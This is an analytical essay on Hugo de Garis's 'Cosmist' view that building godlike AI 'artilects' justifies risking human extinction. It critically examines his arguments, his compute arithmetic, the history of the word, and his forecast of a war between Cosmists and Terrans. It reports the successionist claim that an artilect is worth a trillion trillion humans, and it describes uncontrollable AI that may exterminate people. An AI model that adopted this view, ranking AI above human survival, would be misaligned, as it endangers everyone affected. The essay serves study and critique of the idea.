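# The cosmist position that building godlike AI outweighs human survival

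## What the position claims, and who has been called a cosmist

Several groups with little in common have used the word "cosmism" for their views of humanity's place in the universe. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born artificial intelligence researcher, has used it since 1989 for the view that humanity should build machines of godlike intelligence even though they might wipe humanity out. He holds this view himself, with misgivings about the technology he spent much of his career developing. He worked for eight years in Japan, trying to build an artificial brain from neural circuits that he evolved in hardware, and later ran similar projects in the United States and China.

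In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), de Garis predicted that twenty-first-century politics would center on which species would dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on it. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), which he wrote in May 1989 for a philosophy journal, he turned this into a moral question. His fullest statement is the book *The Artilect War* (2001), which he condensed in a 2008 paper of the same name.

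### Artilects, and the people who want or fear them

"Artilect" is de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect". It means a machine vastly more intelligent than any human, and in 2001 he wrote that the gap could be trillions of trillions of times. In his 1990 article, an artilect is also, "by definition", beyond human control. It experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes that work, and so develops beyond what its makers can follow. He accepts in the article that engineers will build machines that show real intelligence and stay obedient, but he refuses to call them artilects.

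By this definition, someone who hopes for a superhuman machine that reliably does what people want is not hoping for an artilect, so the choice between building artilects and keeping humanity safe results partly from how the word is defined. De Garis later loosened the word. In the book he also applies it to the cleverer household robots of the coming decades, and he proposes "smartilect" for the really intelligent ones. Both versions define an artilect by what it can do, not by whether it feels anything or whether its life goes well for it, although de Garis does expect brain builders to end up with machines that are conscious as well as intelligent.

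A Cosmist, with a capital C to mark de Garis's usage, favours building artilects and accepts the risk that they exterminate humanity. A Terran opposes building them because human survival comes first. (In 1990 the word was "Terra", or "Terrestrialist".) Terrans need not object to useful machines. In the book's glossary, the ban that would satisfy them applies only above a certain level of intelligence. A Cyborgist wants to become an artilect by adding machine parts to their own brain. De Garis calls these people "Cyborgs", but he also uses that word for people who already have the implants. He has never been sure where Cyborgists belong. The glossary lists them as either a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists, and in 2008 he wrote of "two (arguably three)" groups. In a later interview, summarised by the Lifeboat Foundation, he still sorts people into Cosmists, who want to spread intelligence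 into the universe, and Terrans, who fear that superintelligence will eliminate or marginalise humanity.

### Permission, worth and duty

De Garis conflates three claims that a person could hold separately: that it is permissible to risk human extinction to build artilects (permission), that an artilect's existence is worth more than humanity's survival (worth), and that not building artilects would be wrong (duty). The claims appear unevenly across his two main texts, and his position hardened between them.

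He states the permission claim outright in 2001: the Cosmist is "prepared to accept the risk that the human species is wiped out". In 1990 he only implies it, suggesting that whole populations of Cosmist scientists might move to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and "suffer the consequences". That is a much milder permission, since only people who chose the risk would bear it. Even so, he doubts that Terran politicians would agree, because the artilects might come back. By 2001 the risk falls on everybody, including those who voted against. In his 2008 paper he has the Terrans reply that Cosmists are "supremely selfish" to risk other people's lives along with their own.

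De Garis attaches no probability to the risk in the permission claim. He treats the decision as a binary choice between building artilects and accepting the risk, or not building them and avoiding it. But someone might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and refuse a one-in-two chance, and his definition of a Cosmist leaves unclear whether that person is one. It also leaves unclear how to classify an optimist who thinks the danger is negligible and so never has to weigh it against anything. He asks lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide" to wipe humanity out, and counts a yes as a Cosmist vote. His listeners divide roughly evenly, but those who say yes have endorsed running some unspecified risk, without committing to any view about how much an artilect is worth.

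The Cosmist position became notorious for its claim about how much an artilect is worth. In the book, de Garis writes that for Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. The quotation marks are his, and he later attributes the figure to the "diehard" Cosmists. The 1990 article gives no such figure. Taken literally, it implies that anyone who simply multiplied value by probability would give up all eight billion people now alive, for certain, in return for one chance in a hundred trillion of a single artilect. Counting future generations changes little unless the human future would run to something like a trillion trillion people. De Garis probably meant the number only as a way of saying "incomparably more". He does make the comparison in his own voice, however. He asks whether a war that killed billions over his life's work would make him a monster, and answers that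 he pushes on regardless, because not building the artilects would be "an even greater tragedy".

The claim that artilects are worth more than humans does not by itself imply that people may build them. Most people who think that five lives are better than one still deny that a surgeon may kill a patient to save five others with the organs. Similarly, a Terran could grant that a universe with artilects would be better than one with humans, and still hold that nobody may gamble with billions of lives to bring it about. A person could also favour building artilects without thinking them worth more than humans, because they might benefit humans and the risk seems small enough to accept. To get from the superior value of artilects to permission to build them, a Cosmist needs a further principle, roughly that people may do whatever has the best expected result. De Garis does not defend that principle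 when he sets out who the Cosmists are.

In 1990, de Garis raises the duty claim as a question. He imagines that the world has banned artilects and asks whether the ban should last forever. Could one not argue, he writes, that mankind has "the moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution", and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale? In 2001 he states his view directly. He thinks it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity chose never to build artilects, and says that from the Cosmist viewpoint the refusal is a kind of "deicide", or god-killing.

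A tragedy need not be a crime, since nobody does wrong when an earthquake happens. If the absence of artilects would merely be a great pity, a Terran government that banned them would be like someone who declines to have a brilliant child. Murder needs a victim, and an artilect that nobody builds cannot be killed. Calling the refusal to build one "deicide" makes it sound like murder, and so treats a loss as a wrong without giving an argument for that step.

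There is also little sign that de Garis acts on the stronger reading. He says that he is not "100% Cosmist", that he is Terran in public and Cosmist in private, and that he wrote the book because humanity ought to have the chance to stop the Cosmists if most people want to. Someone who thought that refusing to build artilects was comparable to killing a god would not normally leave the decision to a majority. He seems to believe that never building artilects would be a terrible loss, but that the people who stand to die should have a say, and that his own research may continue in the meantime, since he expected human-level machines to be decades away.

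### Whether artilects should come and whether they will

Alongside these moral claims, de Garis predicts that someone will build artilects almost regardless of objections. He recognises that the prediction is distinct from the moral claims, and ends his chapter on the enabling technologies with "Can does not imply ought". Yet two of the six arguments he lists in favour of Cosmism are forecasts. One is that the commercial interests behind intelligent machines will grow too large to stop, and the other is that rival armies will not dare to stop. He concedes that these are "passive" arguments, which will have their effect without anyone arguing for them.

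They are better described as arguments that Cosmists will win. A forecast that military research cannot be stopped is as much a reason for Terrans to be alarmed as for Cosmists to be confident. In 1990 de Garis himself warned that military pressure might keep the research going "until it is too late", and he gave this as a reason to set up a skeleton world government.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the claim that humans have a duty to build artilects. If artilects are inevitable, as he asserts in 2008, nobody can commit the crime of not building them. In his more detailed scenario, stopping is at least possible, because a "nasty incident" leads to a global ban on artilect research and the Cosmists go underground. He also doesn't forecast that artilects will drive humans extinct, and thinks it "definitely" plausible that they would ignore people and leave the planet. A Cosmist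 therefore accepts a possibility of extinction whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

### Whose side the labels are on

De Garis admits that he chose his labels to favour his own camp. At the start of the chapter that presents the Terran case, he tells readers who suspect a bias towards the Cosmists that they are right, and explains that "There is power in labels". He had also coined terms for an earlier cause, when he campaigned in the European media in the 1980s for what he called men's liberation. He credits that period with teaching him that he could push a new ideology to the press.

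The term "Terran" is slanted. It comes from *terra*, the earth, and de Garis glosses the outlook as "inward looking"; in 1990 he had called it provincial. But the Terran position is that nobody should endanger several billion people without their agreement, and someone keen on astronomy or living on Mars could hold it too. De Garis's terms have also puzzled sympathetic readers. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about de Garis's *Wired* interview, Hal Finney (1997) called them a "rather confusing choice".

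### One word, several origins

In 1990, de Garis explained the name "Cosmist" by saying that artilects would probably leave "this provincial little planet" and move out into the cosmos. In 2001, he attributed it to the "cosmic" perspective of the artilects' human supporters. Both times he derived it directly from "cosmos" and mentioned no Russian thinker.

The word "cosmism" already existed in Russian when de Garis began using "Cosmist". Critics had applied it to revolutionary poets who wrote about workers conquering the planets, and it later became the name for a line of Russian thinkers going back to the nineteenth century. The evidence suggests that de Garis did not borrow from them. The references in his 1990 article are to works on AI, computing and the brain. In the glossary to his book, he puts an asterisk next to every term he did not coin, including "cyborg", "nanotech" and "singularity".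 "Cosmist" has no asterisk, so he evidently believed he had coined it.

The dates are also consistent with de Garis having coined the term independently. According to the study *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism*, participants in a series of memorial readings for the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky first identified the Russian cosmists as a group in the late 1960s, and the subject opened up fully in Russia only under Gorbachev. The same study identifies M. Hagemeister as the first Western scholar to use the term "Russian cosmism", in a monograph of 1989, the year de Garis wrote his article. The monograph is in German, which de Garis reads, so he could have come across it. But no source shows that he did, and independent coinage is much more likely.

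The label "Russian cosmism" is a late one, and its scope is disputed. e-flux names Nikolai Fedorov as the founder and divides his successors into a natural-scientific branch, which includes the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, and a religious-philosophical branch, which includes the theologian Pavel Florensky. It places Tsiolkovsky separately. The historian Asif Siddiqi is more cautious. His *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (2016) describes a large, mostly popular literature in English that traces the Soviet space programme to this philosophical tradition, and to Fedorov in particular. The word "invention" in the title reflects how much of the tradition later admirers assembled.

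Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, is the one who adopted the word "Cosmist" knowing who had used it before. Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* credits the names "Cosmist" and "Terran" to de Garis and quotes the definitions from Goertzel's 2024 book. Goertzel's Terrans treat the good of humanity as "the ultimate value", while his Cosmists care more about "the flourishing of intelligence and life and complexity throughout the universe" than about one species. He calls himself a Cosmist in a broader sense that includes this view.

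Goertzel's version keeps only the form of the claim about worth. It does not mention building artilects, human extinction, or how many humans an artilect is worth. Someone who opposed building superhuman machines this century, because they thought a botched attempt might leave the universe with less life and complexity, could meet his definition but would be a Terran by de Garis's.

Six bodies of thought come into the comparison:

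- De Garis would build artilects and accept that they may destroy humanity.
- Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who died in 1903, taught that humanity's Common Task was to overcome death and resurrect every ancestor.
- Tsiolkovsky worked out the theory of space travel and wanted humanity to settle the universe.
- The Biocosmists, a small group active just after the Russian Revolution, demanded immortality and freedom of movement in space as human rights.
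- Goertzel and the writer Giulio Prisco set out a modern cosmism around 2010, built on the values of joy, growth and choice.
- Some effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants faster technological progress, along with other AI successionists, hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, mostly without calling themselves cosmists.

The people on this list share an interest in the universe at large, and most share the name "cosmist". They disagree widely about what should happen to human beings. Fedorov and de Garis are close to opposites, since Fedorov wanted to save even the dead. They also differ on why the cosmos matters. According to the entry in Filosofia, an online encyclopaedia of Russian thought, the basic presupposition of cosmism is that human beings and the cosmos are "symbiotically joined". De Garis starts from the view that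 they are not. He thinks humans are too short-lived and too stupid to belong to the "big picture", and that they could have a part in it only by building artilects.

People called cosmists today also differ in their attitudes to technology. The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* describes how the Izborsky Club, a circle of Russian conservatives, has turned the cosmist heritage into a national ideology of "technocratic traditionalism", which combines industrial power with Orthodox religion. Its president, the novelist Aleksandr Prokhanov, speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism". The club sets this cosmism against transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings by technical means, and therefore against most of what a Western reader of de Garis or Goertzel would take the word to mean.

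## Hugo de Garis's case for building artilects

De Garis came to Cosmism through engineering. He studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia, moved to England in his early twenties, and worked in the computer industry for years before starting a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Brussels at age 40. There he used a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection, to breed neural networks, or simulated circuits of brain cells. He encoded the strengths of all 256 connections in a sixteen-neuron network as a string of 2,048 bits. He generated random strings, used each resulting network to drive a pair of stick legs on a screen, and kept the strings whose legs went furthest. The offspring of these strings had small random changes, and after enough generations the legs could walk.

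De Garis's argument was shaped by the method of breeding circuits. Someone who breeds a circuit can see that it works without knowing how, and in his book de Garis calls the technique a "black art" with no theory to guide it. He expects engineers to make artilects the same way, because a brain has about a quadrillion connections and nobody could design that by hand, so he thinks nobody could predict what an artilect would do.

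In 1992 he moved to Japan, and that summer an engineer told him about a kind of chip that a string of bits can rewire repeatedly. He realized he could evolve circuits directly in the chip, at electronic speed. The next year, at a laboratory in Kyoto, he began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and people laughed at him. For this project, the engineer Michael Korkin built him the CAM-Brain Machine, which could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds and store 64,000 modules, or about 75 million neurons.

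De Garis regards 75 million as a near miss. He also admits that he had no brain to show impatient journalists because the modules still had to be connected. In an undated profile, *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel pointed to a deeper limit, which is that the operator has to specify exactly which outputs a module should give for which inputs. That suits a task like detecting a moving line, but nobody can write down the correct outputs for getting on with other people.

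From Japan he went to a research lab in Brussels, then to Utah State University, and then to Xiamen University in China. There, in 2008, he was starting a four-year project to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules on a budget of three million yuan. He retired in 2010, as Danaylov (2012) reports in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, and began making video lectures on graduate-level mathematics.

De Garis's case for artilects developed over the same two decades, beginning with "What If AI Succeeds?", published in *AI Magazine* in 1989 (Vol. 10, No. 2). He argued that electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster than nerve signals, which travel at hundreds of metres a second. Machines could also add components without any obvious limit and redesign themselves, and each redesign would make the next one quicker. He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists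 of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the atom would lead to.

The 2001 text of the book adds a long chapter on the physics of computing and six numbered arguments for building artilects. A publisher released the book in 2005. In a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008, de Garis cut the six arguments to a short paragraph each. The paper's only reference is to his own book.

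### Three reasons to build artilects

De Garis ranks his "big picture" argument first. Humans live for about eighty years on one planet, around one of 200 billion stars, in one of billions of galaxies. On that scale, he writes, people are of "zero significance". An artilect could live as long as it liked, leave the Earth easily and discover things no human could understand, so it could take part in the universe in a way that people cannot.

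One of the two ideas this argument combines is that size and duration decide what matters. If they do, artilects hardly matter either. The asteroid-sized machine that de Garis describes would contain about 10⁴⁰ atoms, roughly a trillion times as many as a person. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the machine would be only about one part in 10⁴⁰ of it. De Garis remarks that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if the human race disappeared, and the same is true of artilects.

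The other idea is that understanding the universe is good in itself, and that more understanding is better. This doesn't depend on size, and many people who are happy to pay for telescopes believe a mild version of it. But to support Cosmism, understanding has to matter more than human survival, and de Garis gives no argument that it does.

He also weakens his own case with his answer to Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. He thinks it "almost certain" that countless civilisations have already built artilects, and that humans are too primitive to notice them. If he is right, refusing to build artilects on Earth would mean one lineage fewer among a great many, whereas human beings exist only here. A Cosmist can reply that each artilect has its full worth however many others there are. That may be so, but the refusal would still be much less of a "cosmic tragedy",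 since artilects would exist elsewhere.

In his second argument, de Garis presents Cosmism as a "scientific religion". He dismisses the traditional faiths as superstition, but he feels the religious impulse himself, more strongly as his friends die. Cosmism would give scientists like him something to worship that doesn't contradict what they know. He compares an artilect to a pharaoh's pyramid, as a way of leaving a mark after death. De Garis is candid about his motives, and they may well explain why people will become Cosmists. But they are a weak reason to build artilects, which would mainly comfort Cosmists while endangering everyone.

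The third argument, from "building artilect gods", matters most because the other two assume that artilects would be magnificent. De Garis argues that they would be, because they could think vast numbers of thoughts at once, turn asteroids into computing material and learn more science than humanity ever will. In 2008 he called humanity the "stepping stone" to a higher form of being.

Almost everything on this list is a form of power. Most religious believers hold that God is good as well as mighty, and they would find it odd to worship a being for its might alone. De Garis's gods might regard people as vermin, and he has nightmares in which they do. He therefore needs to explain why intelligence and power by themselves deserve devotion, let alone the sacrifice of billions of people, but he offers only his sincere awe and a set of very large numbers.

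### Three forecasts that someone will build them

De Garis concedes that his arguments from economic and military momentum are "passive" forecasts. His argument from human striving is also a forecast and gives no more reason to want artilects than the other two, although he presents it as active. He holds that evolution made humans curious, because those who explored learned faster and survived, and that people will therefore feel driven to build artilects, as Edmund Hillary felt driven to climb Everest. In 2008 he called the outcome inevitable "because we will choose to do it".

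People choose many things they shouldn't, and a genetic origin doesn't make an impulse any better. Evolution also gave humans the fear of extermination, which de Garis ranks among the strongest human emotions and expects to drive the Terrans. If genes could justify what they incline people to do, they would justify both the Cosmists and the Terrans.

One part of de Garis's striving argument does look like a reason to build artilects. He expects the world to become rich and peaceful under a global government, and then bored, and he thinks it will need a great new goal. But any hard project, such as settling other planets or ending disease, would relieve the boredom, and most of them don't risk human extinction. And if artilects can do everything trillions of times better than people, they would leave people with less to strive for.

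De Garis's economic forecast starts with products such as "homebots" that clean, "teacherbots" that adapt to each pupil, and "talkies", conversational computers that give lonely people better relationships than they have with other humans. He thinks that by the time these machines begin to frighten people, millions of jobs will depend on them, as will the fortunes of men like those he has met at the World Economic Forum in Davos, whom he calls "mountains of ego". He expects such men to make their products "warm and fuzzy" and to avoid telling the public how intelligent the machines could become.

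The project's backers must hide where it leads, which counts heavily against it. Cleaner houses and better lessons are real benefits, but they come from machines far below the artilect level, so a Terran could accept all of them without going on to build artilects.

De Garis thinks the military momentum will be even stronger. He expects a rivalry between the United States and China in which neither dares let the other build smarter robot soldiers. He recalls that the shock of the Soviet Sputnik launch in 1957 led Washington to create the research agency that later funded much of American AI. He predicts that if the public turns against the work, governments will make it secret. Worried researchers will resign, the labs will prefer recruits with Cosmist views, and the weapons labs will become "hotbeds" of Cosmism.

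Each country has a reason to build the weapon, because building it first may be safer than letting a rival do so. But that reason exists only because of what the rival might do, and both countries would be safer if neither built the weapon, so this is an argument for a treaty. The same argument applies equally well to nerve gas, and an arms race in nerve gas would not show that nerve gas was valuable.

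### The arithmetic

De Garis bases his claim that artilects would be godlike on an estimate of how fast they could compute. He starts with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at most about ten times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bit operations a second.

He then considers a handheld machine, which would contain around 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stores one bit and can flip in a femtosecond, a quadrillionth of a second, the machine makes 10³⁹ flips a second, which de Garis rounds to 10⁴⁰. He expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but commercial memory is still far from that density. An asteroid-sized machine could make 10⁵² flips a second. The table compares these speeds with the brain's. Its last column, which is not from de Garis, gives the least heat that each would produce at room temperature if every operation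 erased a bit.

| | Bit operations a second | Multiple of a human brain | Least heat if each operation erases a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0.00003 watts |
| Handheld artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ watts |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ watts |

In the book, the asteroid is a thousand times faster, at 10⁵⁵ operations a second. De Garis calculates that it could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second, at about 10²⁵ operations per life. It could also produce 10²⁰ times the sum of human knowledge every second, since ten billion people need about 10³⁵ operations to double that knowledge. He later cut the speed by a factor of a thousand without changing anything else, so his case depends little on the exact figure.

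The heat column shows why de Garis calls heatless computing one of the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century. Ordinary computers destroy information as they work. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information gives off heat, at least kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

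That is a tiny amount, but 10⁴⁰ times a second it adds up to about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so a machine the size of an apple would give off more than 160 times as much. Every second it would release as much energy as about seven thousand one-megaton bombs. The asteroid would give off about 75,000 times as much power as the Sun. De Garis gives none of these figures, but he says that such circuits would explode.

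A reversible computer avoids the problem because it never erases information. It can be built from Fredkin gates, which have three inputs and three outputs, so the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. The machine runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting state. This takes about twice as long, but de Garis argues that without heat, engineers could replace thin chips with solid blocks of circuitry as large as they liked.

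The physics of reversible computing is sound, but it removes only the theoretical minimum on heat. A real reversible circuit generates less heat the more slowly it runs, and de Garis wants every atom to flip in a femtosecond. Correcting errors also requires erasing bits, which releases heat. He therefore assumes the best possible speed and efficiency together, without explaining how a machine could have both.

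Distance also limits how fast an artilect could think. De Garis calculates that a human-level mind running a million times faster could earn a four-year doctorate in thirty seconds, and that an artilect spreading the work over its whole asteroid could do it in picoseconds. Light travels only a third of a millimetre in a picosecond. A rocky body of 10⁴⁰ atoms would be about six kilometres across, and light would take twenty microseconds to cross it, during which each atom could flip twenty billion times. The asteroid could do a huge number of separate small calculations at once, but it could not combine them into one thought at anything like that speed.

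De Garis thinks quantum computing would make all these numbers far too small, because a register of N quantum bits can hold a combination of 2ᴺ classical states. But measuring the register yields only N ordinary bits, and researchers know how to exploit the combination only for certain kinds of problem. He admits that the best machines of 2001 had seven quantum bits.

Even if engineers reached these speeds, the figures would not measure intelligence. De Garis himself pointed out in 2008 that the best supercomputers were already close to 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same as a brain, and were "far from being intelligent by human standards". They lacked the right organisation, which he hoped neuroscience would supply. So the ratio of 10²⁴ describes how much faster a handheld artilect would run, not how much it would understand. The calculation about knowledge repeats the mistake by assuming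 that anything which flips bits faster learns faster. A machine that flipped bits at random would learn nothing, however fast it ran. De Garis also hopes for a future "intelligence theory" that explains why Einstein was smarter than most people, but his estimate gives every human brain the same 10¹⁶ operations a second.

Processing speed is an even poorer guide to worth than to intelligence. Few people think that Einstein's life counted for more than his postman's because he was better at physics, and hospitals do not ration treatment by IQ. If being somewhat cleverer does not give someone a greater claim to live, it is unclear why being vastly cleverer should. De Garis's ratio of a trillion trillion humans to one artilect, or 10²⁴, is exactly the ratio between the speeds of the handheld machine and the brain. He never says that he took one figure from the other, but the match suggests that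 he used speed as a measure of value.

De Garis could have made a better argument. If an artilect contained the experiences of 10³⁰ good human lives every second, anyone who thinks the value of good lives adds up would have to take it very seriously. But this argument requires the machine to have conscious experiences and those experiences to be good, and counting operations cannot establish either. It would also make the machine's intelligence irrelevant to its value. A dull machine that ran a great many happy minds would be worth far more than a godlike physicist with no inner life, which would be worth nothing.

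### The visitor and the bacteria

De Garis explains why he is a Cosmist at heart with a story. A visitor with godlike technology comes to the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into many-celled creatures. There will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis clearly expects people to call this a tragedy, and he adds that the rise of many-celled life was "no picnic for the bacteria", which the new creatures ate in enormous numbers. He then asks what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth will be if people build artilects and billions die as a result. Humans, he argues, could no more appreciate it than a mouse could study general relativity.

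The story is the most persuasive part of the book because it begins from a judgement that most people share. But bacteria have no interests to weigh, so nobody loses anything when an amoeba eats one. The visitor's choice can therefore bring about all of art and science without harming anyone, whereas building artilects would put at risk several billion people with plans and children. Many-celled life also did not wipe out the bacteria, which still live nearly everywhere, including inside us. The matching outcome would be a world in which artilects arrive and humanity continues to thrive, and most Terrans would object to that much less.

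A Cosmist can repair the story by bringing the visitor forward in time. In this version, the visitor comes seven million years ago and stops apes from evolving into humans. Humanity has been a disaster for many animals that can suffer, yet few people wish that humans had never existed. So it seems that a richer form of life can be worth having even if it seriously harms simpler ones. This version is stronger, but it relies on people caring less about animals than about humans. People who take animal suffering very seriously may not share the judgement. Those who do share it usually think that persons have a special standing, which is what the Terrans claim for the people whom artilects might kill.

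Our judgment of the visitor is also suspect, since we owe our existence to the visitor's absence. The descendants of a conquering people may be glad of the conquest, but their gladness does not justify it. An artilect would presumably approve of its own creation whatever harm that had caused, but its approval would be no reason for anyone to accept that harm beforehand.

The best reply is to move the story to a distant galaxy, where the visitor does the same thing to bacteria that nobody on Earth will ever contact. We would gain nothing if life there flourished, but it still seems a pity for it to remain slime forever. If we still think so on reflection, our reaction can't come from gratitude for our own existence, and it supports the general claim that a universe with complex minds is better than one without them.

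The reply succeeds on that point, but a universe that contains human beings already has complex minds in it. De Garis needs the further claim that adding artilects would be better even if it meant losing the humans, and the story doesn't support that claim. Stopping the bacteria seems terrible because we know what they led to. Nobody knows what artilects would lead to, and de Garis himself says that people are "too dumb to know". An artilect might compose something far greater than the Ninth, or it might devote its 10⁴⁰ operations a second to a worthless task, and the story gives no reason to think either more likely.

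### Terran in public, Cosmist in private

For about ten years de Garis presented both sides without choosing. He declared himself a Cosmist after his friends told him that it was hypocritical to ask all of humanity to take a side when he wouldn't. He calls his Cosmism private, but he states it in a published book. His public Terranism consists of raising the alarm, without calling for the work to stop as a real Terran would. His "ultimate goal" is for at least a portion of humanity to become Cosmist and succeed in building artilects.

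His distress about this seems real. His second wife's mother died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he writes that he has lived with the consequences of genocide. He has a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. He would be proud to be the "father of the artificial brain", but he is horrified that he might be remembered as the "father of gigadeath". Gigadeath is his word for a war that kills billions. When audience members told him he deserved to be killed if he carried on, he answered that they were among the first Terrans.

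De Garis continues his work because he thinks it is too early to stop. He argues that until machines come near the human level, robots will take over boring and dangerous work, and that humanity can decide whether to go further once the machines become a threat. This conflicts with his forecast that the industry and the armed forces will be almost impossible to stop once they have grown. If he is right, humanity has to decide before they grow, and everyone who keeps building, including him, helps to take away the choice he wants humanity to have. If they will be easier to stop than he says, two of his six arguments fail.

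Goertzel, who is sympathetic to de Garis, also saw the contradiction. In *Hugo de Garis* he compares de Garis with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, two computer scientists who had warned about some new technologies while continuing to develop others. He thought their conflicts were mild because their work was only indirectly related to their warnings, whereas de Garis was building brains while telling people that brain building might destroy the world.

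### How people received it

De Garis has found it hard to get people to take him seriously. A literary agent called his manuscript "quite well written" but "fantastical". He tried for about a year to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, and Singer replied that he couldn't decide where to place de Garis between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

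De Garis's ideas were less shocking to people who already expected superhuman machines. In his 1997 post, Finney compared them with those of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who also thought that machines would succeed us. Finney noted that Moravec expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for a while, whereas de Garis expected violence much sooner. De Garis was then building a "milli-brain" of a million neurons, and Finney concluded that he had "a ways to go before his machines take over". Meanwhile, the word "artilect" was spreading without de Garis's theory. World Wide Words, a website about English vocabulary, recorded that people had started to use it for devices that learn on their own.

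De Garis sought out opponents. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* includes a headline about his encounter with Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, in Zurich on 22 March 2000, which says that de Garis, the Cosmist, has fired the first shot of the artilect war at Warwick, the Terran. According to the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Warwick expects all human beings to become cyborgs by adding computers to their brains, which on de Garis's own definitions makes him closer to a Cyborgist than a Terran.

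De Garis's forecast of disaster has become far better known than his case for building artilects. The BBC gave him a larger audience in the programme *Human V2.0*, in which he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed whether artilects would be good or bad for humanity. De Garis later summarised Kurzweil as the optimist and himself as the pessimist. Viewers therefore saw him as the one predicting disaster, although he wants artilects to be built. These positions are consistent because his distinctive claim is that artilects would be worth building even if they were bad for humanity, but a debate about whether they would be good for humanity leaves little room for that claim. Danaylov later introduced *The Artilect War* as a "doomsday book", and his summary of de Garis's position describes the war but mentions none of the reasons for wanting artilects.

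Geraci is an exception, because he takes the religious side of the case seriously. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books about robotics, mainly those by Moravec and Kurzweil. In 2010 he adds de Garis as a supporting author, citing his book on the need for a new religion and on the moral goodness of the world to come.

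De Garis fits the first two features well. He feels trapped in a short and petty human life, and he longs for something greater. The third fits him badly, because his godlike machines may not save anyone. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into machines and live forever, so their believers are saved. De Garis considered becoming an artilect himself, but he decided that so little of him would be left that he might as well build one from scratch and treat it as his child.

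Geraci sets aside whether the predictions are accurate and does not claim to have refuted any of this. He worries that religious hopes influence which research gets funded and how the public discusses it. A belief can meet a religious need and still be true, and de Garis, who called one of his own arguments "scientific religion", had never hidden that his beliefs met such a need. Geraci gives writers like him some credit for this openness, and complains that commentators overlook "the intellectual honesty" with which these writers make their spiritual claims.

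## The forecast of a war between Cosmists and Terrans

In de Garis's forecast the Terrans start the war, so the forecast depends on how good their reasons for doing so would be. De Garis gives their case a chapter of his book and tries to write it as passionately as the Cosmist chapter. He says this is not difficult, because part of him is Terran and he finds their case very powerful.

### What the Terrans would argue

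The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might exterminate humanity, and that no goal is worth that risk. De Garis has them appeal to self-defence. A jury will sympathise with someone who shoots a burglar for killing their family, and Terrans will feel the same way about killing people who build machines that might kill everyone. But the burglar has already begun killing, while a Cosmist in a laboratory has attacked nobody, and the Terrans could arrest him or close the laboratory. Self-defence normally covers only necessary force, so the comparison supports closing laboratories long before it supports killing the people who work in them.

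De Garis expects the Cosmists to reply that a small enough risk is acceptable, and the Terrans to ask how anyone could measure it. If nobody can put a number on the risk, nobody can rule out that it is large, so the Terrans will accept only a risk of zero. As a general rule, this would forbid almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that one has no chance of ending the world. The Terrans need a specific reason for suspicion, and de Garis offers the way people treat mosquitoes. People swat them without a thought, even though no twentieth-century scientist could have built one. Humans have also wiped out many species just by taking their land, so a far more capable species can be deadly to a weaker one without malice. That seems enough to put the burden of proof on the Cosmists, although it doesn't show how big the risk is.

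The Terrans would also argue that fear of artilects is itself a reason to ban them. De Garis thinks that humans evolved to fear whatever is suddenly unfamiliar, and that billions of people will become frightened as their household robots grow cleverer. His Terrans say that this fear spoils people's lives whether or not it is justified, and that a ban would end it. He ranks this among their strongest arguments, while admitting that it is less rational than the argument from survival, but it is their weakest. De Garis suggests that the same inherited fear plays a part in racism, and a frightened majority has no right to drive out its neighbours to feel better. Only a real danger could justify the ban, though fear may well decide how people vote on artilects.

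The case that the danger is real depends largely on the breeding of circuits, which de Garis thinks is probably the only way to build an artilect. He calls the advantage of this method "complexity independence". Breeding selects circuits only by how well they score, so a circuit can be more complicated than any engineer could design or follow. Someone patient enough could take apart a finished module and explain it, but that would not help much in predicting the next one. An artilect would have vast numbers of such modules and would keep changing them. De Garis concludes that nobody could work out its attitude to people from its structure, probably not even the artilect itself.

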